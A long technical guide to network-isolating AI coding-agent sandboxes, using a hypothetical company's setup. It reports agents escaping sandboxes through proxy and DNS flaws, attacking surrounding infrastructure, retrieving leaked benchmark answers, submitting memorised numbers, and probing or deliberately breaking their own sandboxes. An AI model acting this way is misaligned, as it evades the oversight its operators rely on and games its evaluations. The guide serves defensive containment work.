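For unattended agents on projects with fairly stable dependencies, the mirror seems the best default, since it removes nearly all of the network reach and leaves packages only slightly less current. A live proxy with restricted egress suits a team whose agents work on many unfamiliar projects. The offline image makes most sense for training and for tests of hacking skill, where agents have strong reasons to look for a way out and the operator knows in advance what each task needs.

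### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began by restricting its sandboxes' connections and eventually took the training of its most capable models offline.

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It examined each affected workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back one large run for longer and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August under new security requirements.

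In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI uses the term "transitive" internet access for a connection that leads out through another system. High-risk workloads may no longer have direct or transitive access. They can use a service that supplies cached web content, and other research may fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval. OpenAI also describes these changes to its design:

- High-risk code runs in virtual machines.
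- Network controls apply at both the sandbox and the cluster, and each layer works independently of the other.
- Neither a sandbox nor a service that an agent has taken over should be able to change its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact.

OpenAI paused training again after an agent got out through name lookups in September. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes the offline environment the company built before resuming. The design is meant to ensure that taking over one sandbox or service isn't enough to reach the internet. Engadget reports that agents get browsers and coding tools, but browse a stored, indexed collection of web pages.

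Here, "offline" refers to the sandboxes. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) notes that the infrastructure isn't physically disconnected and still has the connections it needs to operate.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. OpenAI avoided this by isolating the sandboxes instead. Even so, a security engineer at the company said that training needs many different resources and that thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Each change could add a connection by mistake.

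In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before generating output. Once someone orders a stop, the job can make progress for at most 35 more seconds. Control Room also fails closed, so model requests are blocked while it is down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this fail-closed behavior initially applied only to frontier research.

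Control Room shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but much of the delay in September came before the decision. OpenAI's automated monitor can now trigger a stop itself, which should help if the monitor detects the problem.

Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still presents sandbox containment as its safeguard during research. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal systems. The work it describes is mostly about the models' alignment and OpenAI's monitoring, so a separate test of the network boundary would be valuable.

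### Was the boundary unsound or badly built?

The July incident could mean that this kind of boundary can't hold against capable agents. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, without access to the source code. The same could happen with other package proxies.

OpenAI's later tests support this view. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July the company kept only some connections, for metrics, logging and authentication, and had its own agents attack them. The agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and the flaws gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network limits. Exame adds that researchers had given the attacking agents code and hints, which an agent in an ordinary sandbox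 wouldn't have. The result is still worrying because a determined agent with more time may find some of the same flaws.

The risk of escape rises with the number of services a sandbox may contact. Suppose it may contact five, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find and use. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a separate filter blocks the services from reaching the internet and has its own independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that the agent gets out falls to about 4%. The 10% figure is invented, and OpenAI's tests suggest that the true figure for a strong agent could be much higher.

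The incident could also mean that OpenAI built and ran this particular boundary badly. The package proxy was given internet access only to download packages, but it could contact unrelated sites, and nothing behind it blocked those connections. Agents in different sandboxes could also communicate through it. Acme could avoid both weaknesses with the measures above, none of which requires new technology.

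OpenAI also missed warnings, according to its own report. An internal team saw agents access the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. After the alert, the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general has sued the company, alleging a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

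The July incident on its own fits the second explanation better. Because the boundary lacked such basic protections, its failure doesn't show how a well-built one would have performed. The October tests give the first explanation more weight, but they mainly show that service software tends to have flaws that strong agents can find, so an operator should not rely on any permitted service being free of flaws. Neither the incident nor the tests rule out a boundary that still holds after a service is compromised.

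Acme's agent also has much less reason to attack its proxy. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks were impossible. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. In later tests based on the hardest of those tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time without production safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. But a malicious package in Acme's sandbox could still attack the proxy, even if the model behaves well.

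Acme can measure its exposure without finding a vulnerability. An engineer can log in to the registry proxy as its administrator, with the same control an agent would have after taking it over, and try to connect to an unlisted website, the login server and a running sandbox. If a connection succeeds, an agent in the sandbox could make it too by taking over the proxy.

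## What restricted access does to agents' results

A sandbox that blocks most of the internet also blocks some things that agents legitimately need. The agent with the failing test loses little, because Acme's registry proxy has the library it needs. An agent that has to compile an old program or download a dataset may fail or spend much more money finding another way.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of loss. The researchers built Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds security restrictions to existing tests of coding agents. They applied it to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks such as compiling SQLite, repairing a Git repository and training a text classifier.

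The study covers 12 pairs of a model and a harness. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, while four other models used a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels, which makes 9,612 scored runs:

- **Control.** The agent runs as root, can contact any server and can write to any folder.
- **Non-root.** The agent runs as an ordinary user. The network stays open.
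- **NIST-derived high.** The agent is still an ordinary user, with the remaining routes to extra privileges closed. It can write only to its workspace and a few temporary folders, and a proxy limits its egress to an allow list. The name refers to NIST, the US standards institute, whose catalogue of security controls inspired the rules.

The allow list has 205 domains and comes mostly from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. It includes GitHub, PyPI, npm and every subdomain of amazonaws.com, so it is far wider than Acme's policy. The agents also reach PyPI without a registry proxy. The study therefore can't show how package rules or a release-age check would affect agents' results.

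Under the strictest level, the task success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3% across all 12 pairs. The table shows five of the pairs, with the cost of running all 89 tasks once.

| Model | Success, control | Success, strictest | Cost, control | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $45.59 | $58.88 |
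| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, and its cost rose by far the most. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 1.5 points apart without restrictions and 8.2 points apart with them, so a company that picks a model from unrestricted scores may pick the wrong one. With only three runs per task, though, small differences between models may be due to chance.

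The choice of harness can affect results more than the restrictions do. Without restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of the tasks in Codex and 34.5% in Grok Build.

### How much of the loss comes from the network

Some of the measured loss was unavoidable, because the strictest level makes certain tasks impossible. To find these tasks, Davidovich and colleagues ran each task's reference solution under the restrictions. It still worked for 50 tasks, and for another 32 they wrote a different solution that obeyed the rules.

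The remaining seven tasks require something the rules forbid. Six tell the agent to put files in protected system folders. Only one, which asks for the number of tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face, is impossible because of the network rules alone.

These seven tasks explain much of Grok 4.5's bill. It spent about $48 on them under the strictest level, compared with $1.28 with full access, as calculated by subtracting the cost of the other 82 tasks from the totals. On those 82 solvable tasks, its cost rose by 68%. A spending limit for each task would have avoided much of the waste, since the seven could not be validly solved at the strictest level.

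The original grading programs also rejected some valid work. In one task, the agents built SQLite correctly in their workspace, but the grader checked only the location where root would have installed it. Correcting that grader raised the task's success rate under the strictest level from 0% to 80.6%, so the losses across all tasks are slightly overstated.

On the 82 solvable tasks, the runs ended as follows:

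| Outcome | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root access lowered scores by 5.6 points, and the last step lowered them by another 1.8. That step added network, file and privilege limits together, so the 1.8-point drop can't be attributed to the network limits alone. Four of the 12 pairs scored slightly higher at the strictest level than at the middle one, probably by chance.

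The effect of each restriction also depends on which ones came before it. An agent without root normally can't install system packages with apt, so blocking the package server does little further harm to its performance. The same network rules might reduce performance more for agents that still had root.

The reference solutions show the effect of the network rules more directly. Of the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the network rules alone broke the original in six, contributed to the failure in 11, and had no part in the other 15. In two of the six, the rules blocked an unnecessary installation, which the new solution skips. In the other four, a permitted site had the same files or a suitable substitute.

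Such substitutes were easy to find because the allow list is wide. The reference solutions contact 30 domains, 21 of them not on the list, yet only one task became impossible. Several of the replacement files come from storage under amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent space. Allowing that domain keeps these tasks solvable, but a malicious package could also send stolen data there.

Davidovich and colleagues state that they measured how the restrictions affect performance, not how well they work as security, so their results can't show that a 205-domain list is a good compromise. A policy as narrow as Acme's would probably make more of these tasks impossible, unless the operator supplied the missing files another way.

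### What agents do after a refusal

Of the 3,204 runs at the strictest level, 2,051 have records complete enough to count blocked actions reliably. About a quarter of these (500) had at least one egress refusal, and those 500 runs averaged 10.5 such refusals each. Privilege refusals occurred in 283 runs and file refusals in 158, but seldom more than once or twice per run.

The researchers estimate that 62% of the egress refusals were for a destination the proxy had already refused in the same run. Some of these repeats came from the agent and others from installers that retry automatically, but the records don't show which were which. The proxy returned a bare HTTP 403 error, and nobody had told the agents about the policy. An error message that gives the reason, like the one Zarov and colleagues' proxy returns, might prevent some of these repeats, though the researchers didn't test this.

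The agents rarely gave up. Early stops rose by only 0.3 points between the control and the strictest level, and most of the additional failures were timeouts. Successful runs under restrictions took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same tasks without them.

To see where the extra effort went, Davidovich and colleagues ran each of two tasks 100 times with the restrictions and 100 times without them, using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. They then read all 200 restricted runs. The agent spent almost all of the extra effort on workarounds, either compiling its tools from source or looking for substitute data.

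With restricted access, the median cost roughly tripled in both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% for building a C compiler but fell from 90% to 29% for training an image classifier. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. An operator who bases time and spending limits on unrestricted runs will therefore cut off some agents that would have succeeded.

An agent can get around a blocked site and still not produce a usable result. One task requires an R package for statistical sampling, and in 31 of 36 runs the proxy blocked the main site for R packages. The agents found the package in a permitted repository, and nearly all of them calculated the right values. Every run still failed because each agent had installed the package in its own folder, where a second program couldn't find it.

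The agent with the failing test could make the same mistake with pandas. If it installs the library in a private folder and points only its own session there, the test passes for the agent but fails on Acme's build server. Rerunning the test in a fresh sandbox, from the project's declared dependencies, would catch this.

When a download is refused, an agent can also submit an answer it never worked out. In the impossible Hugging Face task, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, because the grader checked only that the number appeared in a file. In one run, the proxy refused the dataset and the agent never counted anything. The model may have memorised the number.

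### When open access raises the score

Restrictions can also lower a score by removing an unfair advantage. Many coding benchmarks consist of real bugs that have already been fixed in public projects. An agent with internet access can find the fix on GitHub and copy it.

In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, without showing it which runs had passed. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. According to the review, the agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the repository's history, which was inside the sandbox, in 9%.

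Cursor then repeated the benchmark with both sources closed. Each repository started with no history beyond a single commit, and a proxy allowed access only to package registries.

| Model | Standard setup | History and network restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor changed the history and the network together, so these drops don't measure the effect of either change alone. Opus had retrieved the fix for roughly 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points. If the whole drop came from those tasks, Opus could solve about three quarters of them without retrieving the fix.

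Part of the drop might also come from the agents losing access to documentation and other ordinary help. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point under the same restrictions, which suggests that this part is small, but an older model may use the web less in general. Jain adds that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that agents looked for answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

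*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on video game code, comes closer to isolating the effect of network access. It ran five combinations of model and harness on its 20 tasks from public projects with the network open, and again with it sealed. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and those four scored higher than they did with it sealed.

How much network access helps an agent depends on what else the agent can read. Liu and colleagues gave a Qwen model 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks with access to the repository's history and the network, and it solved 65.0%. With both closed, it solved 50.0%. In 19 of the open attempts, the agent took a shortcut to the answer, 17 times through the history and seven times through the network, and some attempts used both. With only 60 attempts, the 15-point gap is a rough estimate.

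For GLM-5.2, files left in the sandbox were a larger problem than network access. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) blocked history, answer files, revealing task labels and the network together, and the model's score fell from 78.8% to 57.3%. According to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's website, the model had read local answer files in 103 tasks and found answers online in 49. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less than one point under the same restrictions.

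Closing only one source of fixes may lead agents to use another. Zarov and colleagues had removed the later history from the repositories, but still caught agents downloading fixes from GitHub. Allowing access only to package registries doesn't fully close the network route either, since a registry may serve the repaired project as a package.

*DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, now blocks all network access except to the model providers. In an audit of an earlier version, 31% of runs had retrieved the original change from the web, although the benchmark disguised the projects' identities. Another 6% had copied from other agents' earlier runs, because the agents shared a host. An egress rule would have stopped the web retrieval but not the copying between agents.

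A benchmark score from an open environment overstates how well an agent will do on Acme's private code, even without access restrictions, because nobody has published the answers to Acme's tasks. Acme would get a better comparison of models from scores in sealed environments or on its own past tasks.

### Leaks during training

A model rewarded for finding leaked answers learns to look for them. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained a nine-billion-parameter model and left the later history in its repositories. The model looked beyond the current commit in about 5% of attempts near the start of training and in 99% by step 200. This raised its average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Network restrictions would not have prevented this, because the answers were inside the sandbox.

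In one set of training tasks, Zarov and colleagues found that the agent had fetched material from the network in 11 of the 19 sessions that earned full reward. They didn't measure how this habit grew, but training reinforces any shortcut that earns reward. Liu and colleagues point out that restricting the environment corrects an inflated test score, but a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining.

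Blocking network access can also make tasks impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues had to remove nine of the 500 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because the tests for those tasks contact live websites. Agents with network access had solved all nine. Without it, the tests timed out regardless of the code the agent wrote, so counting the tasks as failures would have penalized the model for a restriction imposed by the sandbox.

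### Predicting which tasks a policy will affect

The tasks that suffer most are those whose usual solution breaks under the policy. Davidovich and colleagues compared the 50 tasks whose reference solutions still worked with the 32 that needed new ones:

| | Reference solution still works | Reference solution breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Success, control | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, strictest | 71.8% | 54.5% |
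| Average cost compared with control | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |

The two groups of tasks were about equally hard without restrictions. Under the strictest level, the first group's success barely changed, while the second group's fell by 15.8 points. The 32 tasks in the second group accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. An operator can find out which group a task belongs to by running its reference solution, which involves no agent and so doesn't require paying for a model.

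Acme has no official reference solutions, but its finished work can serve the same purpose. An engineer could take 50 recent fixes and do the following for each:

1. Start a sandbox with the agent's exact policy and the code as it was before the fix.
2. Apply the fix, install the project's dependencies from nothing and run the tests.
3. If the tests pass, expect the policy to have little effect on similar tasks.
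4. If a step fails, use the proxy's log and the error message to find the rule responsible.
5. Look for a permitted way to do the same thing, such as adding a package to the registry proxy or putting a large file in the sandbox image.

The network rules will mostly affect tasks that need a particular outside resource. The registry proxy can usually supply a Python library from PyPI. A model or dataset that exists only on one website is harder to replace, and so is a live service that a test calls, though a small local program that imitates the service may be enough for the test. If the policy permits no way to complete a step, a person should do it, or the operator should give the task to an agent with a different policy.

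Checking which domains a solution contacts is quicker than running it, but it gives too many warnings. In Boundary-Bench, the network rules interfered with the reference solutions of at least 18 tasks, and 17 of those had another solution that obeyed the rules. Running the solution is also an imperfect test, because an agent may choose a different method. Even among tasks whose reference solutions still worked, 14.4% of the runs with complete records met at least one refusal.

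To test the release-age check fairly, the proxy in such a trial has to apply it as of the date of the original fix. Suppose an engineer fixed a bug in March with a version of pandas that was then two days old. If Acme replays the fix in November, the proxy serves the package because it is now eight months old, although it would have refused that version in March.

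## Running the boundary in practice

Once Acme has tested its policy on past fixes, it can assemble the parts and let agents work behind them. It also needs a launcher, a program on the host that creates each sandbox, starts the agent and cleans up afterwards.

### One run from start to finish

Acme uses a live caching proxy for packages. The run of the agent with the failing test begins like this:

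1. The launcher creates a network namespace with a virtual cable to the host and loads the firewall rules, which leave the policy point as the only reachable destination.
2. The launcher names the sandbox run-4127 and registers it with the policy point, together with the policy for acme/shop. The registry proxy issues a read-only credential for this run, and the policy point keeps it.
3. The launcher runs a short series of probes inside the sandbox. If any probe gives the wrong result, the launcher deletes the sandbox and the agent never starts.
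4. A set-up script fetches acme/shop and installs the dependencies that the project already declares. The launcher then switches the policy point to the agent's rules and starts the agent as an ordinary user.
5. The agent contacts its model through the policy point, which adds the API key. It runs the tests, and Python reports that there is no module named pandas.
6. The agent runs `pip install pandas`. The policy point recognises a permitted path on packages.acme.example, adds the run's credential and forwards the request.
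7. The registry proxy fetches the index from PyPI through its own outer filter. It removes pandas 3.0.6, which came out yesterday, and returns the rest.
8. pip picks 3.0.5 and requests the file. The registry proxy checks the version again and serves it, and pip unpacks it.

The tests now stop at a second missing module, `sklearn`. The agent runs `pip install sklearn`, and Acme's registry proxy refuses the deprecated name. In shortened form, pip prints:

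```
ERROR: Could not install requirement sklearn because of HTTP error 403
Client Error: Deprecated name, install scikit-learn instead (rule names-12)
```

When a file download fails, pip prints the status line but not the response body, and when an index page fails, it normally hides the details. The registry proxy therefore lists one file for `sklearn`, refuses to serve it, and puts the reason in the status line so that the agent sees it.

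The agent installs scikit-learn, and the tests pass. It adds both libraries to the project's requirements and pushes the commit. The policy point supplies the GitHub token for the push. The launcher repeats the tests in a fresh sandbox, then deletes both sandboxes and revokes their credentials.

### Failing closed

Acme's launcher fails closed in step 3, stopping the run when it can't confirm a control. Two widely used products fail open by default, so they continue when they can't confirm one.

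According to Anthropic's mid-2026 documentation, if Claude Code's shell sandbox can't start because a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the same default for GitLab Duo, whose agents run jobs called flows on a company's build machines. If the sandbox can't start, the flow runs anyway with the same network access as the machine, and a warning appears in the job log.

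GitLab 19.6 added an option called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". When the option is on and the sandbox is unavailable, the job fails with an error. The owner of a top-level group or the administrator of an installation can turn it on, and individual projects can't turn it off.

The argument for the permissive default is that it lets work continue when the sandbox breaks, which happens for ordinary reasons. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, for example, the standard security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. A developer working interactively may see the warning and fix the problem, but in an unattended run the warning goes into a log that nobody has a reason to open because the job succeeded.

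Zarov and colleagues had this problem in their training system. One of their graders was supposed to run the agents' finished programs in a sandbox, but the sandbox never started, and the grader silently ran the programs as root instead. The failure came to light through a server that was supposed to be written in Rust but handed its work to Python.

GitLab says its option can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own image or set-up script. The option checks that the job contains the command `srt`, which starts the sandbox, but the image or script determines which program has that name. GitLab also recommends a firewall on the build machine, which would still limit a flow whose sandbox never started.

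Acme's network design needs no setting to fail closed. The policy point is the only exit, so if it crashes, the agent loses its connections. The launcher still has to check the firewall rules, because a missing rule causes no error.

Stopping is the wrong response only when an agent could gain by ending its own run. Zarov and colleagues considered a grader that would raise an error whenever its sandbox failed, but rejected it because an agent could break the sandbox on purpose. The error would end the session without a grade, and an agent in training might prefer that to a bad grade. They record the failure alongside the result instead. Acme's agent gains nothing by stopping its own run, so Acme can fail closed throughout.

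### Three kinds of start-up probe

GitLab's option checks only that a sandbox program exists, which is weaker than checking what the sandbox blocks. Boundary-Bench, which tests coding agents under security restrictions, checks those restrictions in every new sandbox before the agent starts. Davidovich and colleagues describe three kinds of probe. Direct probes attempt forbidden actions, adversarial probes attempt them indirectly, and enablement probes confirm that permitted actions still work.

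For Acme's sandbox, they might look like this:

| Kind | Probe | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Request an unlisted site through the policy point | Refused with a reason |
| Direct | Look up an outside hostname | No answer |
| Adversarial | Connect to a numeric address with the proxy setting cleared | Fails |
| Adversarial | Repeat this from a nested shell and on another port | Fails |
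| Enablement | Fetch the index page for a known package | Succeeds |
| Enablement | List the branches of acme/shop | Succeeds |
| Enablement | Send the model a one-word request | Succeeds |

The enablement probes also confirm that the sandbox has a working network connection. Without one, it would pass every test that expects a connection to fail. For the same reason, the forbidden address should belong to a server that Acme runs and knows to be up. If the launcher can reach that server from the host but the sandbox can't, the boundary blocked the connection.

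A boundary can also block too much. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a June incident in which a change to the default configuration made flows depend on WebSockets, a type of long-lived web connection. The sandbox's proxy didn't support them, so new projects with the default set-up couldn't start any flows. A probe that opened a WebSocket connection would have caught this before release.

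If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox, records an infrastructure error and tries again in a new one, so the failure never counts against the agent. It also deletes the probes' temporary files.

The probes have to run before the agent does. Zarov and colleagues point out that checks inside a sandbox rely on the tools installed there, which their agents could replace because they run as root. Once an agent has run, a passed check inside the sandbox is weak evidence that the boundary holds, and the launcher should test from outside or start a new sandbox.

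A sandbox starting without errors isn't evidence that its settings loaded, either. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which GitLab Duo also uses, can sandbox a whole program such as Claude Code. If its settings file is invalid, the runtime doesn't start. If the file is missing from its usual place, the runtime starts with the network blocked, and Anthropic warns users not to take this as proof that their settings loaded. Both responses are safe, but only an enablement probe would reveal that the file was missing.

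### Changing the policy during a run

Acme's set-up script needs access to a second repository with shared test data, but the agent doesn't. If one policy covered the whole run, the agent would have access to that repository too.

Zarov and colleagues switch to a narrower policy after setup. The call that requests the switch returns only once the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every old connection, including those still waiting for an outside server to reply.

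The old connections have to be closed when the rules change because many proxies check a connection only when it opens. For example, the set-up script might leave a program running in the background with an encrypted connection to the second repository. The proxy approved that connection under the set-up rules and now only relays its data, so the program could use it for hours without the new rules ever applying. A proxy that decrypts and checks each request would apply the new rules to later requests, but a reply to an earlier request could still arrive after the change.

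The proxy should also start applying the new rules to new requests before it closes the old connections. Otherwise a program could reconnect under the old rules before the new ones take effect.

Closing connections doesn't remove what set-up has left on disk or in memory. In GitLab Duo, the set-up script runs before the sandbox applies. According to GitLab, the script can read every variable in the job, including the login token of the user who started the flow. A malicious package installed at this stage would have access to both the token and an open network. Acme avoids this by running set-up behind the same registry proxy, with the same age rule, and by keeping tokens at the policy point.

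Grading may need a third policy, for instance to let tests fetch their dependencies. If that policy allows more access than the agent's, the launcher should stop all the agent's programs before applying it. Otherwise, a program still running in the background would gain the extra access too.

### Keeping the rules usable

A new policy nearly always blocks something that agents need. A week of ordinary work in a log-only audit mode, like the one in Zarov and colleagues' proxy, should reveal most of the missing rules. Acme should read the log critically, because it lists what agents used, which can be more than they needed. For example, if an agent looks up finished answers on GitHub, the log will make GitHub seem necessary. Audit mode also gives no protection, so Acme should use it only on trusted projects and with a fixed end date.

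#### Who may widen the list

A sensible rule is to let many people tighten the policy but few loosen it. In GitLab's strict mode, for example, a project can add domains to the deny list, but GitLab ignores any it adds to the allow list. In flexible mode, GitLab applies the project's additions to both lists.

Projects make these changes in a configuration file. GitLab reads this file only from the default branch, so an agent's edit in its own branch has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* says the usual branch protection and approval rules cover the file. Reviewers should understand security, because the file also contains the set-up script that runs in other users' flows.

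In Claude Code, approving a domain at the prompt adds it to the allowed list for later, so the list can gradually grow. An organisation can stop this with `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, which blocks every domain the administrators haven't listed. The organisation can't fully stop developers from exempting commands from the sandbox, because Anthropic provides no equivalent setting for the list of exempted commands.

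Software can widen a policy too. Docker's *Local policy* says that kits, the add-ons that prepare a sandbox for a particular agent, may add their own network rules, so an operator should list the active rules after installing one.

Host permissions need end dates as much as package exemptions do. Docker's log shows when a sandbox last contacted each host and how often. If no sandbox has contacted a permitted host for three months, Acme can remove the permission and see whether anyone objects.

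#### Refusals that help

GitLab's *Duo Workflow Flows should gracefully skip repo-level MCP configuration in sandbox mode* describes a sandbox that blocked outside tool servers without clearly refusing the connections. Some repositories listed these servers, and the flows kept trying to connect to them, which wasted running time and filled the logs with confusing errors. The proposed fix is to skip those servers from the start.

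When the proxy refuses an agent's request, it should immediately return a message stating the rule and the reason. It should build these messages from fixed templates, because if it copied in a package's own description, anyone who publishes a package could put instructions for the agent in the refusal.

#### Caching and load

Suppose 200 sandboxes start together and each installs 50 packages. With one request for each index page and one for each file, the registry proxy receives 20,000 requests. If all the sandboxes need the same packages, a cache reduces the downloads from PyPI to 50 files.

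The proxy should cache what the registries send and apply its rules to every request. If it cached the filtered index pages instead, a version could stay listed after its exemption ended or researchers reported it as malware.

If the system fails closed, agents can't install packages while the proxy is down. A shared service therefore needs a second proxy with the same rules. Without one, someone under pressure will eventually open a direct route to PyPI that is meant to be temporary.

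### Logs, alerts and automatic stops

Each log entry should identify the sandbox, because a hundred agents may share one policy point. Docker's log records the sandbox, the host, the rule that decided and the number of requests. For the refused package, Acme's registry proxy might write:

```
2026-11-24T10:15:25Z  run-4127  acme/shop  GET sklearn
  refused  rule=names-12  policy=v31
```

The policy version matters because the rules change. Without it, nobody can tell a month later whether the proxy made a mistake or followed a rule that has since been removed.

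Blocked actions are too common for each one to raise an alarm. Under Boundary-Bench's strictest level, a third of the runs with complete records had at least one, and five of the 88 tasks produced half of them. A single threshold for all projects would mostly flag the few that often have actions blocked, so Acme should compare each project's blocked actions with that project's own history.

Other events are rare enough that operators can stop the sandbox as soon as one occurs. These include calls to the registry proxy's administrative routes and any request for the cloud metadata address. A sandbox that ends unexpectedly is also worth investigating. Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform in 25 of their environments, and some of those attempts ended the agent's own session.

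When such an alert fires, the policy point should close the sandbox's connections first, since that takes effect immediately. The launcher can then pause the sandbox, which preserves the evidence, and let a person decide whether to delete it. If the alarm was false, the run can continue where it stopped. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic stop failed even though the alert worked, so Acme should test the whole process, from alert to pause, with a harmless trigger every few weeks.

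### Signed records of each decision

Whoever controls the machine that holds an ordinary log can change the log. After a serious incident, that may be an attacker or the operator whose conduct is in question.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox that addresses this. Each job runs in its own microVM with no network card. The VM can communicate only through a few channels to a host program that handles commands, connections, secrets and the agent's finished changes. Before the host program starts a command, opens a connection or writes a changed file to the project, it requests a decision from a separate signer. The signer allows or refuses the action and signs a record of it with a key that the agent can't reach.

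The records of a run form a chain, so removing or altering a record breaks the chain. When the run ends, the operator exports the chain as a file, and anyone with the matching trust file can check it without contacting the operator. The published demonstration run has 102 records, 46 of them decisions.

A host that isn't on the allow list goes through these steps:

1. The signer decides whether its own policy permits the connection.
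2. If so, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.
3. The host program sends the person's answer to the signer, which signs it into the record.
4. Only then does it look up the hostname, check the address and connect.

At most 16 requests can wait for approval at once, and a sandbox can make at most 30 requests a minute. This limits how much an agent can wear down the person reviewing them.

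The system fails closed. If the signer stops responding, nothing new can run or connect. If the system can't store a required record, it stops the sandbox and notes the loss, so a reader can tell a missing record from a lack of activity. The signer can also order a "hold", which pauses the VM, or a "quarantine", which kills it. The host program checks for these orders every 2 seconds during the first minute and every 15 seconds after that, or immediately if a decision refers to an incident.

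Ghosh acknowledges that the record covers only what crossed the boundary and omits what programs did inside the VM. For most encrypted connections, it shows which host the agent contacted but not what the agent sent. It also can't establish that a job was harmless. In the simplest set-up, the signer runs under the same user account as the host program, so another program running under that account could forge records.

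Tracekit Box is an early version, and the evidence for it comes from its developer. All 13 end-to-end checks pass, and automated tests with malformed input found nine problems, which have since been fixed. Signed records make more sense for a company that has to show a customer or a regulator what its agents contacted than for Acme, which doesn't need them to fix failing tests.

### What shipped systems do by default

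Existing products differ most in what they leave outside the boundary and what happens when the sandbox can't start.

| System | Default network policy | Packages | Outside the boundary | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell sandbox | No domain allowed in advance; asks about each new one | Asks at first contact with a registry | File tools, hooks and MCP servers | Warns and runs commands unsandboxed, unless a setting forbids it |
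| Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Everything blocked | None until the user allows a registry | Nothing in the session; tools, hooks and MCP servers are inside | Refuses to start with invalid settings; blocks the network if the default file is missing |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user chooses Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Available under Open and Balanced | The host's browser, which opens permitted addresses on request | Running sandboxes stop if the background service shuts down |
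| GitLab Duo, remote flows | The company's GitLab server, GitLab's workflow service and the local machine | Off; one setting opens the common registries | The set-up script | Warns and runs the flow unsandboxed, unless an owner forbids it |
| OpenAI Codex | Off while the agent works (cloud version) | Set-up scripts can download freely; an optional preset covers common registries | The set-up scripts | Stops if it finds no valid proxy (local Linux version) |

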